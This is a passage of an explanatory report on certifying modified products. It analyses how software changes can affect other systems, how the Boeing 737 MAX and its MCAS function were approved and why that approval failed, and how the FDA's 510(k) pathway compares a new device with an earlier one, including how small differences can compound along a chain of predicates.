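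Designers can make the analysis easier by partitioning the software, which keeps programs that share a computer from interfering with each other. IEC (2025), a draft revision of IEC 61508-3, has an annex on techniques for this. It distinguishes spatial independence, where one program cannot overwrite another's memory, from temporal independence, where one program cannot take processor time that another needs. A developer can collect direct evidence of both, for instance by deliberately making one program malfunction and checking that the other keeps working.

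Partitioning doesn't protect a program from bad data that arrives through a permitted channel. For example, a navigation program can send the autopilot a wrong altitude even when the partition between them is working correctly.

### What each technique needs

| Technique | Needs | Can fail because of |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting into four categories | A complete list of parts, functions and characteristics | An item missing from the list |
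| Measuring outward from the change | A condition that engineers can measure on both designs, and an effect that fades with distance | An effect that reappears beyond the last measurement |
| Tracing paths | Known interfaces | An undocumented connection |
| Regression testing | Earlier tests that the effect would cause to fail | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Partitioning | Enforced limits on memory and processor time | Wrong data sent through a permitted channel |

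Guidance from the 61508 Association (2023), a group that promotes good practice under IEC 61508, calls for software developers to keep controlled records of the code, requirements, test results, software taken from elsewhere and every tool used to create or test the program. Without these records, an engineer can't be sure that the edited lines are the only difference between two versions.

Engineers also need a record of the interfaces between components. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) notes that analyses of data flow and control flow rely on good design practice, such as specifying each component's inputs, outputs and dependencies. Engineers have no such specification for the inside of a neural network.

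The requirement that an effect fade with distance is the hardest to carry over from structures to software. Load and heat usually weaken as they spread, so engineers can measure outward from a new wing until they find no difference. But an altitude that is wrong by 1,000 feet can still be wrong by 1,000 feet after passing through five programs. For software and data networks, engineers therefore have to show either that an error has no path to other parts of the system or that something along the path catches it. Showing that there is no path depends on having a complete list of interfaces.

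### Paths that an analysis can miss

Two functions that exchange no data may depend on the same power supply, cooling air, memory or processor. A diagram of what each function does will not show this. The FAA's 2017 best practices list several problems with shared resources as foreseeable sources of software error, including missing partitions, badly managed cache (fast memory that programs share) and competition for resources. For the two most critical levels of airborne software, the agency recommends considering protection that acts while the program is running, because statistical arguments or code analysis may not be enough.

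Timing faults are hard to find by testing. An edit may lengthen one task by a few thousandths of a second, which is harmless until several tasks need the processor at once. If that never occurs during regression testing, every test can pass. When it does occur, the task that misses its deadline may be one that nobody edited and that exchanges no data with the edited task. In its 2003 order, the FAA therefore treated unpredictable timing margins as a warning sign in themselves.

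Pilots and plant operators also connect otherwise separate systems when they read an instrument in one and operate a control in another. The same order had engineers check whether a software change alters crew procedures, workload, warnings or the information pilots use to make decisions. But a pilot's attention is much harder to measure than the strain in a fuselage, and the committee relies on a qualitative evaluation of the helicopter's crew workload. Safety analyses often assume that the crew will recognise a failure and respond in time. A change that makes the failure harder to recognise can undermine that assumption even if all the equipment meets its specification. Boeing made such assumptions about MCAS, a flight control function it added to the 737 MAX, and the crews in two fatal accidents did not respond as Boeing had expected.

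## What went wrong in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first approved in December 1967. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012, using the 737-800 from the previous generation (the "Next Generation", or NG) as the baseline. On March 8, 2017, the FAA approved the first model, the MAX 8, by amending the 1967 type certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people.

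Two official panels then examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, spent two weeks going through Boeing's compliance documents for its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, made up of five experts appointed by the US Transportation Secretary, relied mainly on briefings and interviews for its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). Both panels found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule.

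### Larger engines and a function to correct for them

The MAX's engines burn less fuel than the NG's, but they are larger and heavier, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. As that angle rises, the engine housings produce lift ahead of the centre of gravity and tend to push the nose up further. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, without some correction the aircraft might have failed the FAA's handling requirements at high speed.

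Boeing's correction was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer. If the angle of attack rose too far while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing already had a function of this name on a military tanker version of its 767. It built the MAX's version into the speed trim system, which moved the stabilizer automatically on the 737-800. In its first form, MCAS acted only at high speed and could move the stabilizer about 0.6 degrees at a time.

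Flight tests began in January 2016 and revealed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. A stabilizer must move further at low speed for the same effect, so the new limit was 2.5 degrees. The software change added low-speed values to a lookup table. Revision C of the requirements contained only high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.

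The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment when it filled in the table's remaining values, including those for low speed. But an unwanted command at low speed could now move the stabilizer about four times as far as the original design allowed.

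### One sensor and a four-second pilot

The 737 has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised Boeing for leaving out ordinary protections, such as comparing the sensors or limiting how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in total. Boeing relied mainly on the crew instead, although its own design instructions put such protections first.

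The design could depend on a single sensor because of how Boeing rated the hazard. Boeing rated an erroneous activation as "major" in ordinary flight and "hazardous", the next grade up, near the limits of the aircraft's speeds and manoeuvres. The permitted probability for a hazardous failure is 1 in 10 million. Boeing met that figure partly by counting a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying near those limits, so the system itself needed a failure probability of only about 1 in 10,000. The reviewers objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. FAA guidance does not accept a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe, so a rating of "catastrophic", the grade above hazardous, would have ruled out dependence on a single sensor.

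The ratings in turn depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that they would need one second to recognise the fault and three to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome easily. If they did nothing, it would move the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. MCAS could activate again after the pilots corrected the movement. Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one because it assumed that the crew would restore the aircraft's trim (the stabilizer setting at which it flies steadily without pressure on the controls) every time.

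The four seconds come from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do. The three-second part goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The reviewers found no study that supports either number. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Under the guidance, a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

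Boeing also analysed an MCAS malfunction without taking proper account of what else would be happening in the cockpit. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor that triggers MCAS also sets off a false stall warning, which shakes the control column loudly, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing had a separate analysis of combined failures, but for these sensors it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already considered that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a fault in just one sensor, which is much more likely, far more dangerous than before.

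### Avoiding simulator training

Pilots qualified on one 737 model can move to another after "differences training". At level B, this training is done on a computer, with no time in a simulator. Airlines save money if a new model requires only level B training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each MAX if pilots needed simulator training.

FAA staff were concerned that the changes from the NG, taken together, might call for more than level B. Boeing answered that no earlier amendment project had set such a precedent and that the FAA's guidance did not require considering cumulative effects. The Joint Authorities Technical Review records that the FAA accepted this answer on January 26, 2016, three days before the MAX first flew and so before flight testing led Boeing to expand MCAS.

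Around the time of Revision D, in early 2016, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew operating manual. It had no formal process for specialists in certification, operations and human factors to agree to the removal. The FAA board that set pilot training requirements therefore knew too little about MCAS to assess the training, and did not know it lacked information. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS's operation at low speed. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

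### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor on the captain's side was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it with the electric trim switches on the control column, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too brief to offset MCAS.

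On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring operators to add instructions to the flight manual for crews to treat the symptoms as a runaway stabilizer, a known failure with an existing procedure. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. This crew followed part of the procedure and cut power to the stabilizer's motor. But the aircraft was by then flying fast and badly out of trim, and the pilots could not move the stabilizer with the backup hand-turned wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the crash.

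The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel grows with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. The simulator exercises for new MAX pilots included a runaway stabilizer but didn't specifically teach this. Pilots also couldn't have discovered it in the Boeing engineering simulator that the reviewers tried, because its wheel didn't reproduce the force.

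### Which premises of the argument failed

The argument for approving a derivative starts from the assumption that the baseline was acceptable, which was mostly true here. According to the Special Committee, the flight control system that Boeing adapted for the MAX had operated safely for 200 million flight hours. During those hours, however, a false angle-of-attack reading could not make the system push the nose down repeatedly, so they provided no evidence about the failure that caused the crashes.

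The assumption that the change had only local effects failed in a way the rule was not written to cover. The rule applies to a change and the areas it affects. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so on a literal reading they were outside the affected area. But the sensors did affect MCAS, so a sensor fault now had different consequences. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change". The method that the FAA's rulemaking committee proposed in 2026 would probably have included the sensors, since it extends the affected area to every system that contributes to the same failure.

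Reusing evidence from earlier 737s also assumed that operating conditions, including the crew, had not changed. Boeing carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots respond to false angle-of-attack readings, without formally validating them. It also expected MAX pilots to be experienced 737 NG pilots, and argued for keeping the older style of cockpit alerts because new ones might confuse them. But the MAX was the first 737 model that some airlines, including Air Canada, had bought, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

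Boeing's description of the change was also incomplete. Many of the documents it submitted were revisions of NG documents, so the account of MCAS was scattered among them. According to the reviewers, FAA engineers could not have learned from the submissions what signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing did not update its certification plans to cover the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The reviewers believed that if the FAA had known more, it would probably have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabilizer. They believed the inquiry would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

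The FAA's limited staffing made this worse. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make some findings on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, for five airliner programmes. The FAA at first kept 58 of the MAX's 93 detailed certification plans for itself, but handed over more as the project went on, including the system safety documents covering MCAS. The Special Committee regards such transfers as normal and notes that the FAA handed over the flight control system only after several years of design review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and thought more FAA involvement would likely have produced a safer MCAS.

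The last premise is that the manufacturer has produced new evidence that the changed area is safe. MCAS was in the changed area, yet Boeing never assessed it as one complete function and designed no human factors tests for it. A manufacturer could make the same mistake with a new aircraft, so this part of the failure had little to do with reusing old evidence, except that reuse made the mistake harder to notice. Engineers were revising existing hazard assessments for the speed trim system and the flight control computer. The reviewers thought the engineers had used these assessments mostly to record the design they already had, when they should have been looking for new hazards.

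### Did old standards cause the crashes?

By default, the areas of the 737 MAX affected by the change had to meet the standards in force when Boeing applied for certification. However, the certification basis lists exceptions for about 40 regulations, and parts of the aircraft met standards from 1967. The common account that Boeing got a 1960s aircraft past the regulator under 1960s rules is therefore only partly right. Boeing had to meet the newer version of some of the requirements closest to the accidents, but not of others.

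| Requirement | What the certification basis applied | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| System safety (§ 25.1309) | The latest amendment | The FAA's guidance on how to comply was badly out of date |
| Equipment that the crew uses (§ 25.1302) | Apparently the whole rule, for the whole aircraft | Boeing applied it only in part, and never assessed MCAS against it |
| Crew alerting (§ 25.1322) | Five provisions of the 2010 amendment, plus two "additional design requirements and conditions" | The alerting system did not meet the whole of the amendment |

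The current system safety rule governed the most important decisions, including the hazard rating and the reliance on one sensor. The problem was the guidance, which the FAA had not revised although an advisory group had recommended changes in 2001. The agency did not amend the rule itself until 2024. The rule on equipment that the crew uses was also current, so Boeing could have found the human factors problems with MCAS under standards that already applied.

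The common account is partly right about crew alerting. The list of provisions in the 2010 amendment that the MAX met omits one that requires designers to limit the effects of false alerts, and to give pilots a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when a fault in the alerting system makes it interfere with flying. In both accidents, a false stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of the flight, and the crew had no simple way to stop it. Compliance would have removed this serious distraction while the pilots were trying to work out what the aircraft was doing. MCAS would still have acted on bad sensor data, however, and nobody can show that removing the distraction would have saved either flight.

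Boeing listed 12 changes as "significant" when it applied, and the Special Committee found that MCAS came under the eleventh, "system revisions", so it was legally part of a significant change. Boeing's engineers nevertheless did not consider it "new or novel", partly because it was already flying on the tanker. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed, pointing to important differences between the two versions (the tanker's compared two sensors). It also noted that MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, a use that the regulations had never anticipated. FAA specialists barely knew about MCAS, so having an up-to-date standard for it did little good. They would have had a reason to look at it closely if Boeing had presented it as new.

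### Would a new type certificate have helped?

The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether an application for a new type certificate would have brought more scrutiny, and whether it would have produced a safer aircraft. Every expert answered no to both questions. The committee adds that the FAA uses the same structured process for new and amended certificates, and that amendments let manufacturers bring improvements to proven designs sooner than starting again would.

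The unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the people the committee met worked for the FAA, Boeing or other manufacturers, and they were guessing about something that never happened. The committee describes its approach as collaborative rather than investigative, and it did not do a technical evaluation of the aircraft or Boeing's assumptions.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the changed product rule had worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or human factors. Boeing had presented each change and its affected area separately, regulation by regulation. The reviewers wanted the whole aircraft, including its crew, to be presumed affected until the manufacturer shows otherwise. The FAA's existing guidance on substantial changes concentrated on large structural alterations and did not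 cover changes in software or in the crew's role. The reviewers also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety advances in newer rules and needs a redesign or a new certificate. They did not say that a new certificate would have prevented the accidents.

The panels agreed more about cumulative change than their reputations suggest. The Special Committee also recommended that the FAA examine how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft and how several changes together affect the crew. It warned that old assumptions may no longer suit a system that engineers have adapted many times.

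The experts were probably right that a new type certificate would not have fixed MCAS. The same small FAA office would have reviewed the application, using the same guidance and the same assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and nothing in the process would have forced Boeing to update its safety assessment after Revision C. But they were probably wrong that the aircraft would have been no safer. Boeing would have lost the exceptions available to a changed product, including those for crew alerting, unless it obtained a separate exemption. It would also have had much less room to reuse safety analyses from the 737 NG. A new certificate would therefore have improved the crew's chances after a sensor failed, though MCAS might still have responded to the faulty reading.

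### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA ended the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months. The revised software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked to avoid.

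In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. The act also directed the FAA to work with foreign authorities to re-examine how it treats amended type certificates.

A further provision barred the FAA from approving an airliner after December 27, 2022, if its crew-alerting system fell short of the modern standard. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest members of the family, were still awaiting approval as the date approached. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports that Congress waived the deadline for both models that December and required retrofits in exchange. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required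 Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), the amended law imposes the alerting standard only on designs whose makers applied for approval on or after December 27, 2020.

In exchange, Congress required two features aimed at the problems in the accidents. One is a "synthetic enhanced" angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other measurements to check the physical sensors. The other lets pilots shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Congress waived full compliance for the newest models but extended the most relevant improvements to aircraft already in service, which a standard for new approvals would not have applied to.

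### The MAX 7 and MAX 10 in late 2026

Both models now have FAA approval, again as amendments to the 1967 type certificate. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on August 3, after almost a decade of review. The agency required changes to the flight control software and crew alerting, and a redesigned anti-ice system because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. It either reviewed the flight controls, safety assessments and human factors work directly or did that work itself, whereas it had limited knowledge of MCAS on the MAX 8.

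The FAA then approved the MAX 10 on October 20, 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes it as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. Boeing has 1,555 orders for it, over 30 percent of its MAX backlog. Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to start in 2027. Southwest will be the first airline to fly the MAX 7, but The Points Guy found no MAX 7 flights in the airline's published schedule, which ran to March 2027.

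The retrofit deadlines also run from the MAX 10's approval. From October 2027, the FAA may issue a newly built MAX the certificate it needs to fly only if the design includes both features. Airlines have until October 2029 to fit them to the rest of the fleet, so a MAX without them can legally carry passengers until 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

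## How the FDA compares a new device with an earlier one

Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a company compares its whole device with an earlier one, called the predicate, whereas Boeing had to tell the FAA which areas of the 737 its changes affected. The FDA uses the comparison to decide whether the company may sell the device and how strictly to regulate it.

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* defines three regulatory classes by what it takes to provide "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) give typical examples of each in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*.

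| Class | What the law requires | Usual route to market | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General controls, such as registration, labelling and good manufacturing practice | Most devices are exempt from review | Tongue depressor |
| II | General controls plus special controls for the type of device, such as performance standards or patient registries | 510(k) clearance | Powered wheelchair |
| III | An individual demonstration of safety and effectiveness, because too little is known to write adequate controls and the device is important to life or health or could cause unreasonable harm | Premarket approval | Implantable pacemaker |

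Congress created this system on May 28, 1976. A device first sold after that date belongs to class III by default, even if its risk is low. If the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a predicate, the new device joins the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements. If there is no suitable predicate, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify the device without one. Once classified, that device can serve as a predicate for others.

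### The decision in order

Section 513(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines substantial equivalence, and part 807 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the procedure. The FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014), which came from a review the agency began in 2009, presents the procedure as a flowchart. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Evaluating Substantial Equivalence in 510(k) Submissions* (2014), there were concerns that the program did too little to assure safety, and manufacturers found it unpredictable and opaque.

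| Step | Question | Provision of 21 CFR 807.100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | (b)(3) | No: not equivalent |
| 2 | Do the devices have the same intended use? | (b)(1) | No: not equivalent |
| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | (b)(2)(i) and (ii)(A) | Yes: equivalent |
| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | (b)(2)(ii)(C) | Yes: not equivalent |
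| 5a | Are the methods for evaluating the differences acceptable? | (b)(2)(ii)(B) | No: not equivalent |
| 5b | Do the data demonstrate equivalence? | (b)(2)(ii)(B) | Yes: equivalent. No: not equivalent |

In step 1, the FDA checks the predicate's legal status. Under section 807.92(a)(3), a predicate can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, one that the FDA has moved down from class III, or one that reached the market through an earlier 510(k). The statute excludes a device if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. It does not exclude a device that the maker chose to withdraw, so a legally acceptable predicate can still have a poor record.

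At step 2, the FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which are the condition and the patients it is for. It normally relies on the maker's proposed labelling. Two devices can have the same intended use but different indications. For example, one plate may be for fractures in the middle of a long bone and another for fractures at its ends, but both hold a broken bone together.

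A different indication becomes a new intended use if it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not, or could make a known issue significantly worse. In one of the FDA's examples, surgeons already use a device to destroy small areas of heart tissue, and the maker wants to market it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires destroying tissue in long, connected lines, which increases the risk of damage to the heart and its surroundings. Only a study of patients could show whether the treatment works. The FDA therefore considers treatment of atrial fibrillation a new intended use, although the technology is similar.

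Step 3 of the flowchart covers materials, design, energy source and other features. Only a significant change counts as a difference. If there is none, the FDA finds the devices equivalent and the flowchart ends, although the agency notes that very few submissions rely on descriptions alone.

Most of the technical judgement comes at step 4. A "different question" is one that did not apply to the predicate but is a significant concern for the new device. The FDA gives the example of a tool for dissecting embryos that uses a laser instead of a mechanical blade. The new tool fails because the laser produces heat that could harm the embryo, a risk that did not apply to the blade. A device that opens the airway by applying a vacuum to the outside of the neck also fails when the predicate sits inside the throat, because the vacuum presses on nerves and blood vessels that the predicate doesn't touch.

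The result can depend on how specifically the reviewer words the question, and the FDA's definition sets no rule for this. "Does the tool damage the embryo?" applies to both the blade and the laser, but "Does heat damage the embryo?" applies only to the laser. The FDA also says that new devices commonly differ in technology from their predicates but that it rarely rejects a new device at this step.

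If the questions are the same, the maker must show at step 5 that the answers are at least as good. The FDA first considers whether a description is enough, then whether laboratory tests are, and then whether animal studies are. It asks for clinical data if these are inadequate. In 2014, its main device review office requested clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of submissions. When the technology differs, the agency may by law ask only for the minimum information needed to support a finding of equivalence. That minimum depends on the change. If new software alters how a glucose meter or pulse oximeter analyses a patient's body, the maker may have to test the new version on patients to confirm that it performs as well as the previous one.

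A maker whose submission fails for lack of data can submit again with better evidence. More test results will not help if the new device has a new intended use or raises a different safety question, because either one rules out the comparison with the earlier device. Such a device stays in class III unless the FDA grants a De Novo request.

### Combining several earlier devices

A maker may cite more than one predicate. In the FDA's examples, a new dialysis catheter has a tip like one earlier catheter's and an external section like another's, which is acceptable because all three have the same intended use. A patient monitor can also combine several measurements, each with its own predicate, if they do not interfere with one another. This condition is a limited form of the locality assumption, and the maker has to justify it for the combined device because the predicates were separate machines.

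The FDA does not allow a "split predicate", where the maker cites one earlier device for the intended use and another, with a different use, for the technology. Even if both earlier devices are safe, neither shows that the technology is safe for the new device's intended use. The FDA must be able to answer the first four questions with a single predicate.

After that, at step 5a, the maker may bring in a "reference device", another marketed device that helps to justify a test method or a standard value. The maker can't use it to fill a gap in the earlier steps, and it is less useful if it works in a very different part of the body.

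### One knee implant, two outcomes

The FDA illustrates these rules with an artificial knee whose new coating is called X. Knee implants with coatings A, B and C are already on the market, and so is a hip implant with coating X.

The maker chooses the knee with coating A as its predicate, which satisfies step 1. Both implants replace a knee, so the intended use is the same. At step 3, the technology differs because coating X has a different chemical profile. At step 4, the FDA asks whether the coating is compatible with living tissue and whether it affects how firmly the implant is fixed. Both questions also applied to coating A, so the comparison can continue.

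The maker now cites the hip as a reference device. It explains that the tests used to characterise coating X on the hip also suit the knee, because the coating is in contact with the body for a comparable time and the same mechanical tests are relevant. The FDA accepts the methods. If the results show that the new knee is as safe and effective as the predicate, the FDA clears it.

Now suppose that nobody has ever sold a coated knee implant. The maker of the same knee could try an uncoated knee as its predicate, but the FDA says that a coated implant for a joint that had only uncoated ones would likely have a new intended use, because it is fixed in a different way. The device would then fail at step 2. The maker could not cite the uncoated knee for the use and the coated hip for the technology, because that would be a split predicate. It would have to file a De Novo request or apply for premarket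 approval.

The implant, coating and test results could be identical in both cases. The only difference is whether another coated knee reached the market first. The FDA has a good reason to treat the cases differently, because in the first it has already considered how a coating holds in a knee. But the maker in the first case benefits from that earlier work whether or not it was done well, because in step 1 the FDA checks only that the predicate is legally marketed.

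### Does equivalence show safety?

The best-known criticism of the pathway comes from a case about a pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell its Model 4011 lead. The next month, the agency found the lead substantially equivalent to devices sold before 1976. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. In 1990 her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery, and her physician thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

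Lohr sued in Florida, and Medtronic argued that the FDA's finding was a federal design requirement that overrode state negligence law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). It quoted the lower court's view that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that nobody had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety or effectiveness under the 1976 law. If the earlier device was dangerous, an equivalent one could be just as dangerous. In its letter to Medtronic, the FDA had warned the company not to present the finding as official approval.

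Pacemakers are class III devices, but Congress had let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market until the FDA called for premarket approval of their type. Congress also let in new devices that were equivalent to these, so that the manufacturers of the older devices would not have a monopoly and improvements could reach patients quickly. The FDA then fell far behind with premarket approval reviews. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 class III devices introduced since 1976 had entered the market as substantially equivalent to earlier devices. The Court cited 1987 testimony that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval application.

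In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health policy, reviewed the first 35 years of the 510(k) process and recommended phasing it out, as Dubin and colleagues note. Its committee argued that the process could not become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as it tested for equivalence to an earlier device, because nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale in 1976. The committee did not conclude that devices cleared this way were generally unsafe.

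The FDA replies that it considers safety at every stage of the comparison. A new use or technology that raises a different safety question disqualifies the device, and the maker must supply more evidence as the important differences increase. This is a good answer to the charge that the FDA ignores safety, but it concerns only the differences between the devices. Even extensive data on an implant's new coating won't reveal a fault the implant shares with the earlier one, unless the tests also measure performance against an independent standard.

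The FDA also says that it relies partly on an earlier finding of reasonable assurance for the predicate. The statute partly supports this. Expert panels advised the FDA on how to classify the types of device on sale in 1976, and the class was supposed to reflect the controls needed to make that type safe. A class II device must also satisfy any special controls for its type, which can include performance standards that don't depend on the predicate. But a panel that places a type of device in class II has not examined every product of that type. The FDA's reply is therefore strongest for familiar devices with demanding special controls and weakest for a device like Lohr's lead, which belonged to a class III type still waiting for a full review and which the FDA had cleared subject only to general controls.

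The Court was deciding whether Lohr could sue, on facts from 1982, so its opinion does not assess the present program. In 1990 Congress wrote the equivalence test into the statute and tried to move the riskiest devices towards premarket approval. Recall studies have not established how much protection the pathway gives, partly because the devices that go through premarket approval are riskier to begin with.

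### Reform in 2025 and 2026

The main recent attempt to strengthen the pathway began in 2023, when the FDA issued three draft guidance documents. According to MedTech Dive, they covered choosing predicates, using clinical data and testing implants. The draft on predicates comes closest to the Institute of Medicine's objection, because it concerns which older devices makers should use as a standard. That draft was still unfinished when the FDA set its priorities for fiscal year 2026, which listed it as "under construction".

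*Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the manufacturer Abbott and the trade association AdvaMed asked the FDA in late 2025 to withdraw all three drafts. Abbott argued that the FDA was using guidance to create new requirements for an established route, which would make reviews less predictable and take up more of the agency's resources. AdvaMed said that the drafts went beyond the law and could discourage innovation and harm patient care. It added that withdrawing them would serve President Trump's order to remove ten rules or guidance documents for each new one. Abbott and AdvaMed have a point about the law, since guidance can't add to the statutory test. But their objections are about the burden and legality of asking for more evidence, and they don't address whether a poor predicate can make an unsafe device look acceptable.

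Negotiations over user fees, which pay for part of the FDA's review work, have concentrated on how the agency handles applications. Under the current agreement, the FDA committed to reducing the average total time for a 510(k) decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027. RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* reports that the FDA and the industry have agreed on the wording of their commitments for the next five fiscal years, and that the next agreement will aim for more consistent reviews rather than faster ones.

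The FDA's newest plans concern particular technologies. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. On October 1 it announced its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that these include draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on surgical robots and on AI-enabled devices. The guidance on AI-enabled devices covers what makers should submit before sale and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. AdvaMed had complained that its January 2025 draft treated all kinds of AI alike.

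None of these measures changes the definition of substantial equivalence. The FDA can ask for better evidence within that definition and encourage makers to choose better predicates, but only Congress can replace the comparison with a direct test of safety.

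## What happens over a long chain of comparisons

Each device that the FDA clears by comparison can become the predicate for the next, so the agency may never compare the newest device in a family with the oldest. Because tests have limited precision and reviewers tolerate small differences, a maker shows something closer to "not noticeably worse than the last one" than to "exactly as safe". This relation is not transitive, which means that device C can be noticeably worse than A even if B is not noticeably worse than A and C is not noticeably worse than B. If each comparison showed exactly equal safety, C would be as safe as A.

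### How small differences add up

In an invented example, an implant fails within five years in 20 out of 1,000 patients, and each new model's failure rate can be up to 5 percent higher than its predecessor's without anyone noticing. These increases compound, so after ten generations the failure rate can reach 1.05^10, or about 1.63, times the original.

| Generations after the first device | Worse than its predecessor | Worse than the first device | Failures per 1,000 patients |
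|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 21 |
| 5 | 5% | 28% | 26 |
| 7 | 5% | 41% | 28 |
| 10 | 5% | 63% | 33 |

This is the worst case, since a chain of comparisons allows decline but doesn't cause it. If each model is as likely to be 5 percent better as 5 percent worse, the gains and losses partly cancel, and after ten generations a model typically differs from the first device by about 16 percent in either direction. If makers learn from each model, the family gets safer.

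A 5 percent difference is also far too small to detect before a device goes on sale. A trial would need about 315,000 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 20 failures per 1,000 from 21, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Distinguishing 20 from 33 takes about 2,500 per group. A trial of that size would probably detect the decline if it compared the tenth model with the first, but ten such trials, each comparing a model with its predecessor, would more likely than not all miss it.

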